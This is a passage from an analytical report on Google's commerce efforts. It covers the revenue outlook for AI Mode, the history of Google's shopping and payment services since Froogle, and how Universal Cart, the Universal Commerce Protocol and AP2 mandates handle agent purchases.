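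Google's revenue did not have to wait that long. Advertising on its own sites brought in about $26bn in 2011 and $37bn in 2013, because the number of clicks grew much faster than their price fell. This is also where the comparison with AI Mode is weakest:

| Third quarter | Paid clicks | Cost per click | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | +33% | −15% | +13% |
| 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

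The 2012 figures include clicks on partner websites, so the comparison isn't exact. The combined effect is nearly the same, but in 2012 Google had plenty of clicks and needed to make each one worth more, which it could do by helping shops sell to people on phones. In 2026 the problem is too few clicks, and a better checkout page doesn't help if people never reach the shop. Google has to show more adverts in AI Mode or persuade more people to click on them, and either could make the answers less pleasant to use.

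Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, had the opposite problem, because Google had a huge audience and few adverts to show it. YouTube began selling adverts in Shorts around the world in May 2022 and, as with AI Mode, placed some existing campaigns there automatically. YouTube's advertising revenue then fell year on year for three quarters in a row, by as much as 8% in the last quarter of 2022. A weak advertising market partly caused the fall, but viewers were also spending time on Shorts that they might have spent on longer videos with more adverts.

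By October 2024 people were watching more than 70 billion Shorts a day, and Schindler told investors that the gap in earnings between Shorts and longer videos was starting to close, the trade publication AdExchanger reported. In July 2025, just over three years after the adverts launched globally, he said that an hour of viewing in the US earned as much on Shorts as on longer videos. His claim did not cover other countries.

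Adverts fit more easily into a feed of short videos than into a conversation. YouTube can put an advert between two videos without changing either, and a viewer who dislikes it can swipe past. People use AI Mode for advice, and an advert beside the advice may make them wonder whether someone paid for the recommendation. Google promises to label its adverts clearly, which should help. But clear labels also make adverts easier to ignore, so Google may have to choose between earning more from clicks and keeping the trust people need to go on using AI Mode.

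Phones and Shorts are also selective examples, which people cite because Google succeeded with them. Google's business of placing adverts on other companies' websites has done less well. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of adverts it displayed fell by 14% and its revenue rose by only 1.4%. Two successes out of an unknown number of attempts are encouraging, but they do not reliably show how likely Google is to succeed again.

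If AI Mode took as long as either precedent, its revenue per search would catch up in 2028, counting from its US opening in May 2025. Counting from the start of adverts abroad, it would catch up in late 2029 or 2030. Alphabet could probably afford to wait, since Search as a whole is still growing, but it would be waiting during the years of its heaviest spending on AI.

In October, Ehsan thought the outlook was fairly positive, mainly because currency had been the largest drag. Abu-Fadel was more cautious on 4 November, writing that Alphabet had not provided enough data to show how quickly AI Mode's earnings might improve. The fourth-quarter results will include the first adverts outside the US, but Ashkenazi has warned that the comparison with late 2025 will be difficult, so growth in paid clicks will be a better sign than growth in revenue. If paid-click growth rises above 8%, the new adverts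 are probably beginning to work.

On present evidence, better advertising is likely to close part of the gap and could close all of it. Some of the shortfall exists only because Google had not yet sold AI Mode adverts in most countries, and should be easy to recover. Recovering the rest depends on whether people will click on adverts after an AI has answered their question. If they won't, Google will need to earn money from what they buy, which it has been trying to do since 2002.

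## Google's record in commerce since 2002

Froogle, Google's first shopping service, earned nothing from purchases because it didn't charge anyone. It opened in December 2002 as a search engine for products. It gathered prices and photographs from shops' websites or from lists the shops sent in, and users could sort the results by price before following a link to the shop. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, it told investors that Froogle's results were "relevant and unbiased" because shops could not pay for a place in them. Search Engine Land's *Google Product Search To Become Google Shopping, Use Pay-To-Play Model* quotes the passage.

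Few people used Froogle. It had 5.9 million US visitors in March 2007, 28% fewer than a year earlier, according to InformationWeek's *Google Rebrands Froogle, Adds Personalization Features* (2007). Google staff had already written in a 2006 internal document that "Froogle simply doesn't work", according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017).

Google renamed the service Google Product Search and moved its listings into ordinary search results. From 2008, Google began putting them at or near the top of the page in Europe and pushing rival price-comparison sites down. Traffic to Google's service eventually grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. The European Commission fined Google €2.42bn for this conduct in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024, as Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping case* (2025)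 records.

In May 2012 Google (2012) announced that the US service would move to a "purely commercial model" under the name Google Shopping. From 17 October the service, which had begun as Froogle, became a form of advertising. It listed only shops that paid and ranked them by relevance and bid, much as Google ranked its other search adverts. Google argued that shops would keep their price and stock information more accurate if they were paying. It had some reason to think so, since many had ignored its instruction to include tax and delivery costs in their free listings.

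### Google Checkout

Google Checkout opened in June 2006 as a way to pay on other companies' websites. A shopper saved a card with Google and could then buy from any participating shop with a single login. Google charged the card and passed the money to the shop. Google (2006) set the fee at 2% of the sale plus 20 cents, or $2.20 on a $100 order. PayPal charged between $2.20 and $3.20 for the same order, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions.

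Many shops did not pay even that, because Google processed $10 of a shop's sales for free for every $1 the shop spent on search adverts. A shop that spent $1,000 on adverts and took 200 orders of $50 each saved $240 in fees, in effect a 24% rebate on its advertising. Google also put a Checkout badge on the adverts of shops that used the service, to make them stand out. Google was therefore using payments to sell more advertising from the beginning.

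Shops lost interest once these benefits ended. By 2013 the fees were 1.9% to 2.9% plus 30 cents, and only seven of the 500 online retailers in the best-known industry ranking still processed payments through Checkout (Digital Commerce 360, 2013). The founder of one of them, a seller of safety signs, said he had joined mainly for the badge and that the fees weren't worth paying after Google dropped the badge in 2012. Another retailer had removed Checkout because too few customers used it, and eBay had banned it.

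Google's explanation was that larger merchants wanted to process payments themselves. Checkout was also hard to build into a website because it calculated tax and delivery charges and managed orders as well as taking payments. In May 2013, *An update to Google Checkout for merchants* (Lawyer, 2013) gave shops six months to leave the service, which closed on 20 November.

### Google Express and Buy on Google

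Google's most ambitious attempt began in March 2013 as a same-day delivery test around San Francisco. Customers ordered online from nearby branches of chains such as Target, and Google couriers collected and delivered the goods. According to *Retailers pass on Google Express* (Gupta, 2014), customers paid $95 a year or about $5 an order, and 35 retailers paid Google a commission on each sale. Google had reportedly set aside up to $500m for the service, although people close to the company told CNET the figure was "quite exaggerated", according to Search Engine Journal.

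Delivery was hard to make profitable however much Google spent on it. Members got free delivery on orders above $15. A 10% commission on a $15 order would bring in $1.50, and Google had to send someone to collect the order from a shop and take it to the customer's home.

Three retailers, American Eagle, Office Depot and the grocery chain Lucky, had left Google Express by October 2014. None gave a reason. Google later stopped making deliveries and turned Express into an online marketplace where retailers shipped their own goods. It had 938 merchants in early 2019, when Walmart left after less than two years (Digiday's *Walmart’s exit from Google Express brings up questions about the marketplace’s future*). Google merged Express into Google Shopping later that year.

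By then Google was also running Shopping Actions, which opened in March 2018 and let people buy from several retailers without leaving Google. In an example from Google (2018), a man searches for hand soap, sees a listing from Target and adds the soap to his Google Express cart. Google described this cart as "universal" eight years before it launched Universal Cart. The cart worked in Search and on Google's voice assistant, and he could pay with a saved card. Retailers paid a commission only when a sale went through. It ranged from 5% to 20% and averaged 12%, according to the marketing agency Seer Interactive.

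In May 2019 Google added a guarantee that it would help if an order arrived late, wasn't what the shopper expected or led to trouble over a refund (Chatterjee, 2019, *Making it easier to shop across Google*). This partly closed what Webster calls the accountability gap, so Google has been willing to take on part of this responsibility before. The guarantee did not attract enough buyers to save the service.

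Google next tried removing the commission. *Buy on Google is now open and commission-free* (Ready, 2020) announced in July 2020 that sellers would soon pay nothing and could use PayPal or Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, with the service. The number of sellers rose from 5,644 that month to 7,432 by the end of the year, when Walmart's marketplace had nearly 70,000. Sales were tiny. In *Google’s marketplace is free for sellers. The results so far are mixed* (Modern Retail, 2021), one seller of T-shirts and toys said he got about nine orders a month from Google. He received at least 100 a day in total, so Google accounted for no more than 0.3% of them. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the founder of the research firm Marketplace Pulse, said that sellers gained nothing from zero fees if they made no sales.

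In May 2021, Bill Ready, Google's president of commerce and payments, said on a podcast, "We’re not a retailer, we’re not a marketplace" (Modern Retail, *‘We’re not trying to be a retailer’*, 2021). He said Google wanted to help people find products and sellers, which usually meant sending them to the seller's own website.

The statement had only recently become accurate. Google had spent 2018 to 2020 recruiting sellers, including at trade conferences, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Google Kills Its Shopping Marketplace*, so Ready was presenting a retreat as a principle. The final closure, on 26 September 2023, counts for less as evidence because the marketplace had already failed. Google had stopped charging commission three years earlier and, as his statement shows, had stopped wanting to be a marketplace two years earlier. A spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that Buy on Google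 had been "a small feature that a very limited number of merchants used" (*Google To Shutter Buy On Google Program In US*, 2023). Google replaced it with links to the merchant's own checkout page, with the product already in the cart.

### The wallets

Google Wallet, which opened in 2011, let people pay in shops by holding a phone against the card reader. At first it worked on only one phone model, on the US network Sprint, while the other three big mobile operators backed a rival. Google relaunched it as Android Pay in 2015 and renamed it Google Pay in 2018. In 2020 Google released a new Google Pay app with payments between friends and offers from shops. It also planned to offer bank accounts through the app, but abandoned the plan the next year before opening any. In 2022 Google brought back the Wallet name for a separate app that holds cards and tickets. It closed the Google Pay app in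 the US on 4 June 2024, saying that Americans used Google Wallet five times as much.

In PYMNTS, Webster counted these as four failed instalments, but the first three were largely one service under different names. People can still tap to pay with Google Wallet, so that service has lasted fifteen years. The 2024 closure ended little more than payments between friends in the US.

The wallets were also a weak test of whether Google can earn money from purchases, because it charged neither shops nor banks when someone tapped to pay. It had hoped to earn money from offers and advertising instead. Apple did charge banks for Apple Pay.

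### Why the services failed

Observers give four main reasons for this record, none of which fits every case: people were used to shopping elsewhere, merchants found Google's services costly to adopt, Google did not control delivery, and its advertising business competed with those services for space and attention.

| Service | Shoppers' habits | Cost to merchants | No control of delivery | Competition from advertising |
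|---|---|---|---|---|
| Froogle | Some | None | None | Strong |
| Checkout | Strong | Strong | None | Some |
| Express | Some | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Buy on Google | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong |
| US wallet apps | Strong | Some | None | Weak |

Delivery is the easiest to judge. It was central to Express, which depended on other companies' stock and had to pay for couriers. Antonio Moreno-Garcia, a professor at Northwestern University, told Gupta that Amazon mostly ships from its own warehouses, which gives it better control of its stock, while Google needed a close link with each retailer's systems. But PayPal succeeded without delivering anything, and eBay built a large marketplace where sellers shipped their own goods. The lack of warehouses therefore can't explain the end of Checkout, and it only partly explains the end of Buy on Google.

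The cost to merchants was a serious problem for Checkout, but Google's 2020 experiment shows that it mattered less later on. Sellers in 2020 paid no commission, many could connect through software they already had, and the T-shirt seller found the system fairly smooth, yet they sold almost nothing. Search Engine Journal pointed out one remaining drawback, that a shop selling through Google loses the chance to sign the customer up to its mailing list. That might have put sellers off, but it doesn't explain why so few shoppers bought from the thousands of sellers who joined.

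This leaves habits and advertising. A survey by the research firm Forrester, cited in AdExchanger's *Google Goes Shopping*, found that in 2011 about 30% of web users went straight to Amazon to look for products, while 13% used a search engine. In *For Google, Checking Out Is Hard To Do*, the retail consultant Rick Watson argues that people come to Google to go somewhere else, and that nearly every attempt to keep them on Google has failed. *Google AI Shopping* (2026), by Lengow, which sells software for managing product listings, similarly concludes that the technology worked but Google could not change where people shop.

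Froogle's history weakens me-too explanations of this kind, because people changed their behaviour once Google put its product listings at the top of the page. Those listings only sent people to other shops, so they do not prove that people would have bought from Google. But Google never gave Buy on Google the same prominence. Shoppers had to open the Shopping tab and then filter the results to find it. Kaziukėnas said it was "virtually invisible to most shoppers", because paid adverts took most of the best places.

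Google might have preferred it that way for the same reason as in the shoe shop example, which is that clicks can pay better than commission. At the average commission of 12%, a $50 sale earned Google $6. If one click in 50 ended in a sale, that came to 12 cents a click, and a retailer bidding 40 cents for the same space would have been worth more than three times as much. Commission would have won only if about one click in 15 produced a sale. (The 40 cents and the one in 50 are illustrations.)

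Webster's explanation, that advertising absorbed each commerce project, therefore best fits Buy on Google and Froogle, which became an advertising product. It partly fits Checkout, which Google ran partly as a discount on adverts. It poorly fits Express, whose couriers took no space on the results page, and the wallets, which had trouble with mobile operators and with Apple, which kept contactless payments on iPhones to itself until 2024. The evidence is also circumstantial, because it comes from where Google put its listings and from outside analysts such as Kaziukėnas and Watson, rather than from the managers who made the decisions.

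### Where Google has succeeded

Paid product listings are Google's clearest success in shopping. Within about a decade of the 2012 change, Google had become the largest advertising network for online retail, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Google Promised a Marketplace but Then Gave Up*, even though it had no share of retail sales. Its advertisers included the Amazon merchants it had once tried to recruit for its own marketplace, who now paid Google to send shoppers to Amazon.

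Google earns money from these listings mostly through clicks, so they don't show that it can rely on commission. But when it introduced Product Listing Ads in 2010, some advertisers could choose to pay per sale instead of per click, according to Search Engine Land. Paying per sale is very close to paying a commission, and Google could charge this way without running a checkout, delivering parcels or handling refunds.

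Google Play, its shop for Android apps, is a much more direct counterexample to the claim that Google has never won in commerce, unless commerce means only physical goods. For most of its history it has kept 15% to 30% of what people pay for apps and for extras inside them. It had $11.2bn of revenue and about $7bn of operating profit in 2019, according to figures that US states disclosed in a lawsuit against the company.

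When Google closed Checkout to outside shops in 2013, it kept a payment service in its own shop, Google Play, where most app developers moved automatically to Checkout's successor (Google, 2013). App developers had few other ways to reach Android users, and for many years Google required most of them to use its payment system for digital goods. A shoe retailer, by contrast, can sell through Amazon, its own website or a physical shop. Apps also have no stock or delivery costs, so developers can bear a 30% commission that a shoe retailer could not.

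Google may lose some of that power. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €430m over its rules on how Google Play developers can direct customers to offers elsewhere, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Google Play is a very profitable commission business, but it operates under conditions Google doesn't have in retail and may not keep in apps.

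Google Pay in India is almost the reverse case, with many users and little income from payments. Google launched it in 2017 as Tez. It runs on the Unified Payments Interface, a national system that moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. For years it has handled roughly a third of the system's payments, second only to PhonePe. Indians readily adopted a Google wallet once it worked with nearly every bank and was free to use, which is good evidence against the idea that people won't trust Google with their money. However, since 2020 Indian rules have prevented banks and payment companies from charging merchants for ordinary payments of this kind, so Google has to look for revenue in loans, bill payments and offers instead.

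Travel is probably the closest parallel to shopping in AI Mode, because flights and hotel rooms take research, are expensive and are supplied by other companies. Google bought ITA Software, which supplied flight data, for $700m and opened its flight search in 2011. It also built a hotel search, and for several years let hotels pay a commission after the guest's stay instead of paying for clicks. People could book some rooms and flights on Google's own pages, but Google closed those pages in 2022 and 2023, much as it gave up completing sales through Buy on Google. The search services stayed open, and travel remained profitable for Google, with the big booking sites still spending heavily on its adverts.

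### What "never won" can mean

Google has never built a lasting business from commissions on physical goods that other companies sell. The broader claim that it has never won in commerce is false, because of Google Play. Even as a claim about shopping alone, it is too broad, because Google has earned a great deal by sending shoppers to retailers.

The evidence even for that is narrower than a list of closed products suggests. Froogle was free, Checkout charged a payment fee that Google often waived, and the wallets charged nothing. Only Express and the buying services that grew out of it or ran alongside it took a commission on goods, between 2013 and 2020, and they amount to almost a single attempt. That attempt failed even after Google offered a guarantee and cut its commission to zero, which is a poor sign for any plan that needs shoppers to buy on Google's pages. It is much weaker evidence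 against a plan in which retailers pay Google more for customers who go on to buy.

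## How Google's shopping agents and Universal Cart work

Google's current shopping tools send orders to retailers, which make every sale themselves. The most visible tool, Universal Cart, holds products from many retailers and lets people pay for some of them without leaving Google. It became available in the US on 15 October 2026, after Google had spent about a year introducing related tools.

| Date | Tool | What it does |
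|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Records, in signed form, what a shopper has allowed an agent to buy |
| 13 November 2025 | Purchase on a price drop | Buys a product on the retailer's website once it falls to the shopper's price |
| 11 January 2026 | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Gives agents and retailers a common format for products, orders and payments |
| 12 January 2026 | Business Agent | Answers shoppers' questions in Search on behalf of one brand |
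| 15 October 2026 | Universal Cart | Holds products from many retailers and leads to checkout |

Google announced Universal Cart at its I/O conference on 19 May and promised it to US users "this summer" (Google, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*, 2026), but SiliconANGLE's *Google to embed AI shopping features in multiple services with Universal Cart* (2026) described the rollout as already under way that day. The cart launched about three weeks after summer ended, when Ganapathy's *An intelligent new shopping cart* (2026) announced that it was available in Search and the Gemini app.

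The October results give limited evidence about Google's plan. Universal Cart contributed no revenue because it launched after the third quarter ended on 30 September, and Google had less than two weeks of experience with it when executives spoke to investors. The quarter may include some purchases of single products, because Google had offered a UCP checkout in AI Mode since earlier in the year.

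Google's simplest shopping agent buys a product when its price drops. A shopper chooses a product, size and colour, and sets the most they will pay. When the price falls that far, Google asks them to confirm, then buys the product on the retailer's website with their saved card. The feature began with Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify sellers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). Google's software has to work through each retailer's checkout pages much as a person would, which is slow and can fail when a retailer redesigns a page. UCP avoids this by letting Google's computers exchange messages directly with the retailer's.

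Business Agent is a chat service in Search that works for the retailer rather than the shopper, answering product questions in the brand's own style. *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping era* (Srinivasan, 2026) lists Lowe's, Michaels, Poshmark and Reebok among its first users. Retailers switch it on in Merchant Center, where they manage the product information they give Google. Srinivasan also described plans to let it complete purchases. A shopper could then get advice from one Google agent and buy from another, with only the second working openly for the seller.

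Google presented more tools for retailers at an event on 16 September. MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Support Shorter AI Commerce Timelines* (2026) lists interactive video adverts on YouTube, "conversational attributes" for product listings and a dashboard called AI Performance Insights. The attributes are extra facts about a product, such as answers to common questions. The dashboard compares how often a brand and similar brands appear in Google's AI services. Google had announced versions of the attributes and the dashboard earlier in the year, so the September event mostly extended existing plans.

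### One purchase, from question to return

Suppose a shopper asks AI Mode for a cabin suitcase under $150 with a laptop compartment. Google searches the Shopping Graph, its database of more than 60 billion product listings. Retailers supply much of the information, including prices, stock and photographs, through Merchant Center. They can also use the conversational attributes to state which laptops fit in the compartment, a detail an ordinary listing may leave out.

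AI Mode shows her five suitcases, and she asks two more questions about them. Google now knows what she wanted, which suitcases she compared and which she rejected. The retailers know none of this unless she visits their websites.

She adds a $120 suitcase from one retailer and packing cubes from another to Universal Cart. The cart shows each item's price history and alerts her if a price falls or a sold-out product returns. It also adds any promotional codes it finds, according to *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026). Because Google built the cart on Google Wallet, it can consider her loyalty schemes and suggest the card with the best rewards. In Google's example, a shopper collects computer parts from several shops and the cart warns that two of the parts will not work together. No single retailer could easily give that warning, since each sees only the part it is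 selling.

When she decides to buy, the next step depends on what each retailer supports. The suitcase retailer supports what Google calls native checkout, in which she pays on Google's pages. Google asks the retailer to open a checkout for one suitcase and sends it her delivery address. The retailer replies with the price, tax and delivery options, so it sets the final amount even if the price in the Shopping Graph was out of date. She approves the total and pays with Google Pay. Google Wallet supplies her encrypted card details, and the retailer's payment company charges the card.

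The shop that sells the packing cubes supports only a cart transfer. Google sends it the contents of her cart, the shop recreates the cart on its own website, and she pays there. Google's *Cart API*, the technical guide to this function, says the transfer is one-way and gives the shop a chance to sell her something else. The transfer resembles the links that replaced Buy on Google in 2023.

Her one Universal Cart therefore produces two orders. Each retailer is the merchant of record for its order, however she paid, and has its own delivery times and returns policy.

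The suitcase retailer sends her a confirmation and ships the suitcase. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* also requires the retailer to tell Google when it has accepted, shipped and delivered the order, and to provide a tracking number. Google shows this information on its "My orders" page, which could become a convenient record of purchases from many shops.

If the suitcase arrives with a broken wheel, she has to contact the retailer. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* requires each order record to include a link to the order on the merchant's website. The retailer decides whether to accept the return and pays any refund. It then sends Google an update, and the status on "My orders" changes to "Returned" or "Refunded".

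| Step | Who holds the information | Who deals with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Question and recommendations | Google | Unclear if the advice was wrong |
| Universal Cart | Google | Google |
| Final price, tax and delivery options | Retailer, which sends them to Google | Retailer |
| Payment on Google | Google Wallet, the retailer and its payment company | Retailer, or the bank that issued the card |
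| Payment on the retailer's website | Retailer and its payment company | Retailer, or the bank that issued the card |
| Delivery, return and refund | Retailer, which updates Google if she paid there | Retailer |

This division of work suits Google, which learns a great deal about what people want while retailers handle the expensive tasks. But it leaves most of Webster's accountability gap open. The shopper gets a better record of her order than she would after clicking an ordinary link, but Google has no role in deciding whether she gets a refund. In this respect, the new checkout offers her less than Google's 2019 guarantee did.

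Google has dealt more directly with the poor placement that hurt Buy on Google. Rijo reports that in May 2026 Google extended its UCP checkout from AI Mode to ordinary search results. In October, Google put Universal Cart on the Search homepage. If few people use the cart, poor placement will be a much weaker explanation than it was in 2020.

### How UCP connects agents with shops

Before UCP, every AI service that wanted to sell a retailer's products needed its own connection to that retailer. Google's engineers give the example of 50 services and 50 retailers, which would need 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections. With a common standard, each service and each retailer builds one connection instead of 50, so the total falls to 50 + 50 = 100.

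According to the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Core Concepts*, a shop publishes a file, called a profile, at a fixed location on its website. The file lists the functions the shop supports, the payment methods it accepts and the addresses where agents can send requests. It also contains public keys, which agents use to check that a message came from the shop.

| Function | What an agent can do with it |
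|---|---|
| Catalogue | Search the shop's products and check current prices, stock and sizes |
| Cart | Collect products before the shopper has decided to buy |
| Checkout | Open a purchase, change it and complete it |
| Order | Receive updates about delivery, returns and refunds |

Shops can add extensions to these functions, such as discounts, delivery options, loyalty points and payment in instalments. A small shop might offer only a cart, and a large one everything.

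The agent has a profile too, and includes its location with every request. The shop compares the two profiles and works out what they have in common:

1. It keeps only the functions that appear in both profiles.
2. For each of these, it chooses the newest version that both support, and drops the function if they share none.
3. It removes any extension whose main function has gone.

If an agent supports checkout, discounts and loyalty points, and a shop supports a cart, checkout and discounts, the two can use checkout and discounts together. If they had no version of checkout in common, they could use neither, because a discount needs a purchase to apply to. The agent and the shop need no earlier contact, so in principle an agent can place an order with a shop it has never dealt with.

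An agent makes three main requests to create, update and complete a checkout. Rijo describes Google's demonstration with an imaginary flower shop. The agent asks for a $35 bouquet, and the shop opens a checkout with a price of 3500, because UCP expresses prices in whole cents to avoid rounding errors. The agent then submits the discount code 10OFF, and the shop takes off 350 and returns a total of 3150, or $31.50. The shop calculates the total each time, so an agent that misread the offer could not give its user a lower price.

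UCP also separates the company that stores a card from the company that charges it. The agent gets encrypted card details from a wallet the shop accepts, such as Google Pay or Shopify's Shop Pay, and passes them to the shop, whose own payment company charges the card. This keeps card numbers away from the agent, which is sensible when the agent belongs to a start-up the shopper hardly knows. It offers less protection from Google, which runs both an agent and a wallet.

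To use Google's checkout, a shop needs a payment company that can process Google Pay, but it does not need a Google Pay button on its own website. The checkout uses the ordinary card numbers saved in Google Wallet, according to a Google help page for merchants. Google has also promised to add PayPal and instalment loans from Affirm and Klarna.

Anyone can extend UCP without asking permission. Each function's name begins with a web domain written backwards, as in `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` for the standard checkout, and only the domain's owner can define functions under it. A retailer could define a gift-wrapping function under its own domain, for example. An agent must reject a definition that comes from the wrong domain. This check shows who wrote the definition, but not whether the author is honest.

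The first version of UCP, in January, covered only checkout, payment and orders, the last steps of a purchase. In March, Gupta (2026), in *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates*, announced a cart, a catalogue and a way for shoppers to connect their existing accounts with a retailer. The April version added all three. The August version added loyalty schemes and collection from local shops, according to *Universal Commerce Protocol* (Handa, 2026), a Google presentation to the web standards body W3C. UCP has therefore expanded from payment to earlier steps in shopping, including product search, which Google already knew how to do.

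The figure of 100 connections slightly understates the work. UCP reduces the technical work, but each AI service can still set its own conditions for retailers. Google requires each retailer to provide an access key, complete a series of tests and sign an agreement. If 50 services did the same, a retailer would build one connection but need 50 approvals. A standard also saves less work when it has rivals, and OpenAI published one with the payment company Stripe in September 2025.

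### What AP2 adds

When the woman in Chicago presses the payment button herself, there is little reason to doubt that she agreed to buy the suitcase. If she instead tells an agent to wait for a good price, and it buys the suitcase three weeks later while she is asleep, the retailer needs to know that she gave the instruction and her bank needs to know that the agent followed it.

AP2 provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the shopper authorised. A digital signature is a code that a person's device calculates from the text of a message and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and if someone later changes the message, even by one character, the check fails. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, there were three kinds:

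- An intent mandate records what the agent may buy when the shopper is absent.
- A cart mandate records the exact products and price.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

Suppose her mandate allows one blue cabin suitcase, from either of two brands, for no more than $100. The agent finds one at $96 and asks the shop to open a checkout. A shop that uses AP2 with UCP must also sign its replies, so the agent has proof that the shop offered that suitcase at that price. The agent compares the offer with the mandate and buys. If delivery raised the total to $104, the agent should not buy. If it bought anyway, the signed records would show that it had exceeded its limit.

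Google also presents the mandates as helpful for returns, because the shopper and the merchant can look at the same signed record. They would help in Webster's example of a shopper who receives a size 42 instead of a 24, where each side could otherwise blame the other. If the mandate specifies 24 and the agent ordered 42, the agent made the mistake. If the mandate and the order both specify 24, the retailer sent the wrong size.

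Mandates have two limits, however. A vague instruction produces a vague record, so a mandate to buy "jeans that fit me" would do little to settle a dispute. And proof of who made a mistake doesn't determine who pays for it. In *Agentic Commerce's Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust*, the research firm Forrester raises a harder case, where an agent orders the wrong product because AI-generated product information was inaccurate. The agent may have followed its mandate and the retailer may have sent exactly what was ordered, but someone still has to pay for the return, and the signed mandate doesn't establish who.

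AP2 launched with more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US, with checkout built into Search*). In May 2026, Google was still planning to bring AP2 to its own products "in the coming months", starting with Gemini Spark, its AI agent for consumers. Universal Cart needs AP2 less, because the shopper normally approves each purchase.

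On the October earnings call, Google's executives described agents that would both shop and pay. PYMNTS presented these agents as the company's next step, which seems right, because the cart Google had launched two weeks earlier finds, saves and compares products but leaves the decision to a person. By 23 November, Google was also letting Gemini shop within a budget, which is much closer to what the executives described and to the purchases Google designed AP2 for.

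### Who can buy and sell

Universal Cart is available only in the US. At launch, Google named Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair as participating retailers, along with Shopify merchants such as Fenty and Steve Madden. Shoppers can sometimes check out inside the cart, but may have to finish on the retailer's own website (Southern, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*). As of May, Google planned to bring the cart to YouTube and Gmail after Search and Gemini.

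Google's plans for other countries concern the UCP checkout, which it promised in May to bring to Canada and Australia within months and to the United Kingdom later. Its help page now covers products sold in Canada and Australia, but merchants there won't get the Merchant Center tool that helps them connect until early 2027. Constantin points out that Google's plan does not mention the EU, where Google is in dispute with regulators over how it displays shopping results.

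Google also intends to use UCP for hotels and restaurant deliveries. People would book a room in AI Mode or order a meal during a conversation in Google Maps, according to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026). Handa's presentation lists Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton, Marriott, DoorDash and Uber Eats among the supporters. Hotels may suit the system better than suitcases, since there is nothing to deliver and a booking costs enough to justify research.

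A retailer cannot join Google's checkout just by adopting UCP. In September, Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* still described an early-access programme for pilot merchants in the US that others could ask to join through a form. By early December, Google was gradually opening the tool to more US merchants.

Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* lists different requirements for each kind of checkout. A retailer that transfers shoppers to its own website must match its product codes with Google's and show that its cart function works. To offer native checkout, it must also support the three checkout requests, set up a system for sending order updates and accept an additional agreement. Google's support staff review the connection before it goes live. Only products that the retailer has marked for native checkout get a "Buy"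 button.

Transfers are quicker to set up and keep the customer on the retailer's website, so many retailers will probably start with them. That would help Google fill the cart with products but also make the cart more like the listing service Webster described in March.

### Who controls UCP

Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard and Best Buy. A technical council decides what goes into the standard. Its founding members were Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined on 24 April, according to a Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) press release, which left six of the council's 16 seats empty.

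Amazon's membership was a surprise because eight months earlier it had blocked Google's and several other AI companies' software from collecting information from its website. A seat on the council lets a company influence the standard but does not oblige it to sell through Google. Walmart helped develop UCP and sells through Universal Cart but has no seat.

More than 112 people have contributed to UCP since January, by Handa's count. That is respectable for a young technical standard, but it is weak evidence of how many shops use it.

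### How many shops support UCP?

Two counts from the same month, May 2026, found 26 shops and more than 5,000. A third, from August, covered only 12 websites.

| Counted by | Date | Method | Shops found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | May 2026 | Searched the code of more than 3 million websites for the location of the UCP profile | 26 |
| UCPChecker | 12 May 2026 | Requested the profile from each shop on its list and checked that it was valid | 5,294 |
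| Lumar | 22 August 2026 | Requested the profile from 12 selected websites | 4 |

The figure of 26 comes from Originality.ai, which makes tools for checking online content. PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* explains that the company used PublicWWW, a search engine for the code behind web pages. But a shop can publish a UCP profile without mentioning it in its pages. An agent can find the profile in a known location even when a search of the pages would miss it. The method was therefore likely to miss most shops with UCP profiles.

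UCPChecker, which keeps a directory of shops that support UCP, used a much better test by requesting the file directly from each shop. *The State of Agentic Commerce* reports that the directory's total rose from 4,014 in April to 5,294 on 12 May, an increase of almost a third. The count includes only shops that UCPChecker checked, so the true number was probably higher.

Nearly all of these shops used Shopify. Only 47, fewer than one in 100, offered the kind of connection that *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) associates with shops that built their own UCP systems. The rest had UCP mainly because Shopify provided it.

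Both counts became out of date on 17 June, when Shopify turned on UCP for all the millions of shops it hosts, without most of their owners doing anything. Rijo's explainer was still using the figure of 26 in September.

In August, Lumar, a company that tests websites, checked 12 sites and found four public UCP profiles, all on shops hosted by Shopify. The sites were hand-picked, so they can't show how common UCP is, but they included several of its best-known supporters. Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Etsy and Nike had no public profile. Lumar's *UCP profile* concludes that the visible use of UCP comes from Shopify's default setting rather than from retailers in general.

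That conclusion is fair for public profiles, but it understates what the large retailers are doing. Target, Walmart, Wayfair and Nike were among the launch retailers for Universal Cart two months later. They presumably connect to Google privately, which Google's system allows because each retailer tells Google where to find its profile and gives it an access key. This works well for Google and the retailer, but doesn't help a smaller company's agent, which would look for a public profile and find none. For now, the largest retailers' support for an open standard therefore mainly benefits Google.

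The number of shops where people can pay without leaving Google would be more useful for Universal Cart, but none of the three counts measures it. A Shopify shop may have had a UCP profile since June, but its products get a "Buy" button on Google only if the shop also takes part in Google's programme.

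## How a purchase could earn Google money, and how much would be needed

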